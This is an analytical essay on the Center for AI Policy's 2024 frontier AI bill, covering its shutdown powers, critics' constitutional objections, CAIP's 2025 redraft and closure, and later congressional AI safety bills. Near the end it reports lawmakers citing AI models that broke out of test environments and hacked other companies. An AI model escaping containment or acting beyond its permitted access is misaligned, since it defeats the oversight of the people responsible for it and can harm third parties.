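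In 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026). The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took both offline for everyone. The government had found a way to act without a law like CAIP's, as thezvi expected, but it was indirect and had side effects. It also cut off access to finished models without stopping anyone's training.

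Thezvi's argument supports a power to stop one dangerous project better than it supports a moratorium on the whole industry for up to a year, because most developers under the moratorium would have done nothing to cause the emergency. CAIP's 2025 bill included compensation for innocent parties. Under a later proposal, described in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could throttle a model before ordering a full shutdown, and the company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours.

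CAIP's measures would not have stopped a training run in a country that ignored them. A commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a repost of thezvi's review, complained that the bill had no plan for diplomacy and barely recognized that other countries could build advanced AI. Another replied that the United States sets trends and many governments would follow its lead, but a domestic statute can do little to ensure that they do.

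### Chilson's charges and Green-Lowe's reply

Chilson wrote that the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. Green-Lowe, in the letter of 8 July 2024, called the figure inflated and said that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Neither quoted the clause, and thezvi's review describes only the president's declaration, so the published accounts don't show which figure is correct. They could both be partly right if an order could last six months but needed the president's approval after two. They agreed on the more important point that an appointed official could begin a shutdown alone. Even two months is about as long as the GPT-4-sized run would have taken on ten thousand chips.

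Chilson listed weather forecasting among the systems the agency would govern, but Green-Lowe was closer to the text. The bill named weather models among the systems that qualified for the fast-track form. A short form is not an exemption, so "explicitly exempts" goes a little too far if that list is what Green-Lowe meant. But few weather models would have needed even the form. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a leading weather model of 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 chips. At the chips' top speed, that comes to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the Tier 2 threshold. GraphCast would therefore have been in Tier 1, which carried no duties.

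Green-Lowe had a weaker case on open-source users. Chilson had written in Reason that open-source projects would have to verify and track the identities of all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest", a phrase Chilson quoted from the bill. Green-Lowe denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users, citing their exemption from application fees and the instruction that regulators treat them fairly. Both provisions exist, but neither is about identity checks. The scoring criteria did include knowing customers' real identities and being able to trace a system's use.

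Chilson's version is too broad, because those criteria applied only to high-concern systems and most open-source projects would never have been subject to them. But the practical result for a frontier open-weight model would have been much as Chilson described. It is unclear whether the identity check was a firm condition or one scoring factor among several. Thezvi, who summarized it as a factor, also wasn't sure whether "customers" meant a model's end users or only the companies deploying it.

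### What Congress and the courts could undo

The Administrator could also have stopped a run by changing the rules while it was under way. If a new rule had lowered the benchmark limit from 80 percent to 60, a Tier 2 system scoring 65 would have become high-concern, and its developer would presumably have had to stop and apply for permits. The clauses that let rules take effect quickly and survive challenges therefore contributed to the Administrator's power to stop a run.

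The bill would have let the Administrator skip the 60-day wait for congressional review of a rule. The president can already waive that wait by executive order for emergencies and national security, but the bill would have given the power to an agency head. Congress could still disapprove the rule afterwards. thezvi understood that courts could also review the Administrator's finding, but this is doubtful because the Congressional Review Act bars court review of determinations made under it.

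Congress could still have rejected a rule by joint resolution, but this would have been hard. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the president would usually have appointed the Administrator. Even after a rejection, the Administrator could have issued a similar rule under the clause on rules that differed by 20 percent. The clause covered consequences as well as thresholds, so raising a fine from $1 million to $1.2 million would have been enough. The new rule would have taken effect at once if the Administrator again found delay too risky. Thezvi proposed that an agency should instead flag any rule that resembled a rejected one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or change its mind.

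These clauses were not drafted carefully. The 20 percent clause cites section 802(b)(2) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, but the ban on reissuing a rejected rule is in section 801(b)(2). Another clause protects the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but section 11 deals with appeals in thezvi's numbering. A court would probably apply both clauses as intended despite the errors.

Section 6(g) addressed the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court refuses to let an agency decide matters of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly authorized it. In 2022 the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to move power generation away from coal, although the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency wide authority over pollution. CAIP tried to supply the authorization in advance. The section said that Congress meant to delegate the job of reducing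 major security risks by "any and all of the methods described in this Act", authorized the agency to make policy judgments, and directed courts to interpret the law broadly.

The bill's delegation of authority would have helped the agency defend measures the bill spelled out, such as permits and moratoriums. It would have helped less with a measure not in the act, since it covered only "the methods described". Thezvi disliked how broad the language was but doubted that Congress could keep up with AI if it had to approve each decision separately.

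War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, has since invoked the doctrine in a lawsuit, filed on 23 June 2026, against the directive that took Anthropic's models offline. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's decision that February against President Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion argued that no existing statute authorized the directive. That argument would have been much harder to make against a shutdown order under CAIP's bill.

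## How did Washington receive the bill, and what became of it?

Politico's service for professional subscribers covered the launch on 9 April 2024 and reported that the bill had no congressional sponsor. Green-Lowe told Politico that CAIP had held about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill about the draft and four briefings for congressional staff. The group had registered its first lobbyist only the previous December. No congressional office appears to have publicly endorsed or criticized the bill, so the reactions on record come from think tanks, bloggers and supporters of AI safety.

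Offices may have stayed silent for reasons other than disliking the bill. Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that most offices back a bill only if they think it can pass, and that staffers often asked CAIP what another group thought of its policy. CAIP had launched the draft without announcing any backers, which gave a cautious office little reason to be the first to support it.

### A launch without backers

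On launch day, one AI safety supporter worried that publicizing a bill nobody had backed made the effort to govern AI look bad. CAIP seemed to be trying to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable. The supporter feared this would backfire, but also called the launch a high-integrity action. Jules Robins hoped the bill would at least move the window toward regulation, but wasn't confident that Congress would consider it.

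The political writer Jeremiah Johnson was harsher. In thezvi's paraphrase, Johnson called the bill terrible and abjectly incompetent, and thought it could only hurt the cause of regulation. Thezvi suspected Johnson said this hoping people would believe it and make it true.

To check the charge, thezvi gave the bill to an acquaintance who worked on political causes unrelated to AI, without revealing any opinion of it. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and well thought out, "a very good v1". This is the opinion of one anonymous reader, chosen by a blogger who liked the bill, and the draft's wrong cross-references show that nobody had checked it closely enough. But its detail on permits, appeals and penalties suggests competent drafting.

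The acquaintance mainly objected to creating a new agency. An existing department already has managers, specialists and enforcement staff, while the Administration would have had to hire them before it could judge an application. Thezvi considered the question open, since a new agency might move faster, attract better people and develop a culture suited to the job.

### Was it an unconstitutional prior restraint?

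Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. American courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional.

Thezvi replied that libertarian critics say this about every bill, so the warning was weak evidence about this one. That may be a fair description of Cato, but it doesn't answer the argument. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers a better test of it. Mark and Scher work at organizations concerned with AI risk and favor restrictions on dangerous models, so their concessions to the other side deserve more weight than their reassurances.

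The First Amendment matters only if the law restricts speech, so Mark and Scher consider the parts of an AI model separately. They think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, and a model's output, as the user's speech. They think it probably doesn't protect model weights, which instruct a machine.

The closest precedent is about encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government required a license. A district court held that the code was speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion, so it isn't binding. The panel didn't extend its reasoning to object code, the form of a program that only machines read, and Mark and Scher compare model weights to object code.

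If a court had treated building or releasing a model as speech, CAIP's permits would have been what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint. Courts allow these if the licensing scheme has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. CAIP's bill provided for court review, and its 60-day deadline was at least meant to make decisions prompt.

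The bill did worse on the other two safeguards. It would have let officials score applicants on open-ended criteria, especially a company's reputation, and courts distrust that kind of discretion in licensing. Applicants would also have had to show that they qualified for a permit, and anyone challenging a stricter rule would have needed clear and convincing evidence. A court that considered training a model to be speech would have had good grounds to reject the permit system as drafted.

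The government could have argued that the rules were content-neutral, meaning they restricted what a system could do and not which ideas it expressed. Mark and Scher think that content-neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech would not need the procedural safeguards. But they concede that a court might see a test for bioweapon instructions as a restriction on content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They take some comfort from a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for two designated terrorist groups without proof that either planned an imminent attack.

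The emergency powers were more open to legal challenge than the permits. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium on development would come close to a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by proving "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In their account, a court accepted such a claim in 1979, when it stopped a magazine from printing what was supposedly the recipe for a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar material. A president who halted the whole AI industry would have struggled to prove that every company affected would cause such damage.

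Duffield therefore had a point about the scoring system and a stronger one about a moratorium, but the law doesn't support the certainty of "abjectly unconstitutional." "Unprecedented" also goes too far, because federal agencies already certify aircraft designs, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, though none of those products generates text.

### The severability clause

A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. CAIP's version opened by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It kept the rest of the act in force unless that would be "counterproductive for the goal of reducing major security risks". It also directed courts to amend an unconstitutional portion instead of striking it in a way that left the act ineffective.

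Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, said the clause came close to declaring that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". Thezvi also thought it looked bad at first, but changed position after reading it closely. The second part is weaker than a standard clause because it lets courts strike down more of the law if keeping the rest would make people less safe. Thezvi considered the third part good government. For example, if the Supreme Court had refused in 2012 to treat the Affordable Care Act's insurance mandate as a tax, a clause like CAIP's would have let the Court turn the mandate into one.

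Mittelsteadt misread the text, which required courts to reduce risks only as far as the Constitution permitted. But thezvi's defense of the third part has a serious problem, which thezvi partly anticipated by adding "if legal". Federal courts can interpret a law narrowly to avoid striking it down, but they refuse to rewrite it. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court declined to rewrite a statute because writing laws is Congress's job. A judge would probably have ignored the instruction and struck down the portion anyway, so the clause made the bill easier to criticize and did little for CAIP.

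### A narrower plan and a new draft

CAIP soon asked Congress for a narrower set of measures. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), published on 24 July, offered three short proposals on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, and omitted the bill's permits and tiers. CAIP explained that the election and the party conventions left little time for major legislation. It kept the larger bill as its long-term proposal and spent the following months revising it.

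The Responsible AI Act of 2025 came out on 29 April 2025. Green-Lowe described it as a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A new Frontier AI Administration would review each audit before issuing a deployment permit. CAIP's summaries do not describe a training permit, which was the most intrusive of the four permits in the 2024 bill.

The new draft also covered far fewer companies. The Center for AI Policy exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and those that built narrow systems. The compute threshold apparently rose a hundredfold to 10^26 FLOP. That figure is less certain because it comes from a critic, who said the definition of frontier AI used it "in some cases". Green-Lowe replied to the critic without disputing the figure.

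The new draft also replaced the form for every chip transfer with a reporting rule for wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter. It allowed private lawsuits only by groups that had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. It let the agency update the technical thresholds, and expressly included gains in algorithmic efficiency as a reason to do so, which directly addressed the problem of a fixed number.

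These changes answered many of the objections to the first draft, especially the low threshold and the burden on ordinary developers, but the bill remained ambitious. Green-Lowe still wanted the government to be able to pause AI development, and argued that it couldn't do so without knowing who owned the chips and data centers. CAIP did not advocate a pause, partly because congressional staffers responded to the idea with "blank stares" and quickly ended the meeting. In Green-Lowe's experience, staffers invited CAIP back when it talked about mandatory audits.

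### CAIP runs out of money

CAIP had little time to promote the new draft. In May 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the group had about $150,000 in cash and needed $133,000 a month, so it would have to lay off its staff at the end of May unless donors stepped in. It had closed by early June, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* attributed the closure to a lack of funding. CAIP had reached its full size of ten employees only in January.

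In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure checks to CAIP after a half-hour video call, and the group's main difficulty was finding people to hire. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that had turned CAIP down, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some told CAIP that other projects looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

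A former employee partly blamed CAIP itself, saying that it had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members had left early over its direction. The same person thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy compared with research. A commenter who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking AI safety groups to their wealthy backers had made donors nervous.

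None of these accounts includes the 2024 bill among the reasons donors stopped giving. Its reception probably wasn't the main reason, since donors were still giving readily after its launch, but it could have contributed to the reputation Green-Lowe complained of.

By then CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices on all subjects. Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence was that three senior members' offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, such as giving a safety office more power. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices, citing Washington custom, and none of those bills passed.

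### What Congress proposed later

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the first of the later bills, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), on 19 December 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and notify a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then have reviewed the model within 90 days and banned its deployment if the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks were inadequate.

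Romney's bill didn't require approval for training, and it defined deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could have used even a banned model internally. It also didn't state that a developer had to wait for the review to finish, and left such timelines to later regulations. Only Congress could have changed the compute threshold. Green-Lowe complained that the bill did nothing about AI systems that might pursue goals of their own.

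Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework CAIP had commented on, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Its requirements also started at 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to join a testing program at the Energy Department. Those that refused could not have deployed their models and would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill set no minimum score, so a developer that cooperated could have released a model that did badly on the tests.

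Three stronger proposals followed in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organizations to check models, much as CAIP's 2025 draft did.

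The FRONTIER Act was milder at first. Its first version, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and others in July 2026, based duties on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post, traces it to the draft Great American AI Act, which used the 10^26 threshold. ArcaMax reported that the draft applied its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

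The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closest in scope to CAIP's 2024 bill. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Department's AI testing center could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. CAIP's training permit similarly included a compute budget and a declared maximum for capabilities.

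| Proposal | What triggers it | Approval beforehand | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP, 2024 | 10^24 FLOP to register; 80 percent on a listed benchmark for permits | Before training and deployment | Halt at 80 percent, refusal of permits, emergency moratorium |
| CAIP, 2025 | $1 billion in training costs; apparently 10^26 FLOP | Before deployment, after a private audit | Refusal of permits, emergency powers |
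| Romney, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, with conditions on purpose | Notice and evaluation before deployment | Ban on deployment |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Compulsory testing, no passing score | Ban on deployment for developers that refuse testing |
| FRONTIER, 2026 | Developer size, in the July version | Independent checks, no binding federal standards | Government can block dangerous models |
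| MONITOR, 2026 | Advanced models | Before release | Refusal of approval; government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI, 2026 | Frontier models | Government tests before internal or external use | Block on release, emergency halt orders |

None of the five congressional proposals appears to require a permit for training. Each puts its regulator inside an existing department, as thezvi's acquaintance had recommended, whereas both of CAIP's drafts called for a separate agency. The features the proposals share with CAIP's bill, such as outside audits and emergency orders, are too common in AI policy to show that anyone borrowed them from CAIP. Romney and three of the co-sponsors also had little time to borrow, because they published the framework for their bill in April 2024, the same month CAIP launched its own.

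The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give other reasons for acting. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. Green-Lowe had expected Congress to act after a "warning shot" of this kind and wanted CAIP to have a plan and contacts ready, but CAIP had been closed for more than a year when these proposals appeared.

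None of the five is law. Romney's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that senators did not expect a Hawley safety bill to advance, though this may not have been his 2025 bill. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with Maloy as its only Republican backer. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
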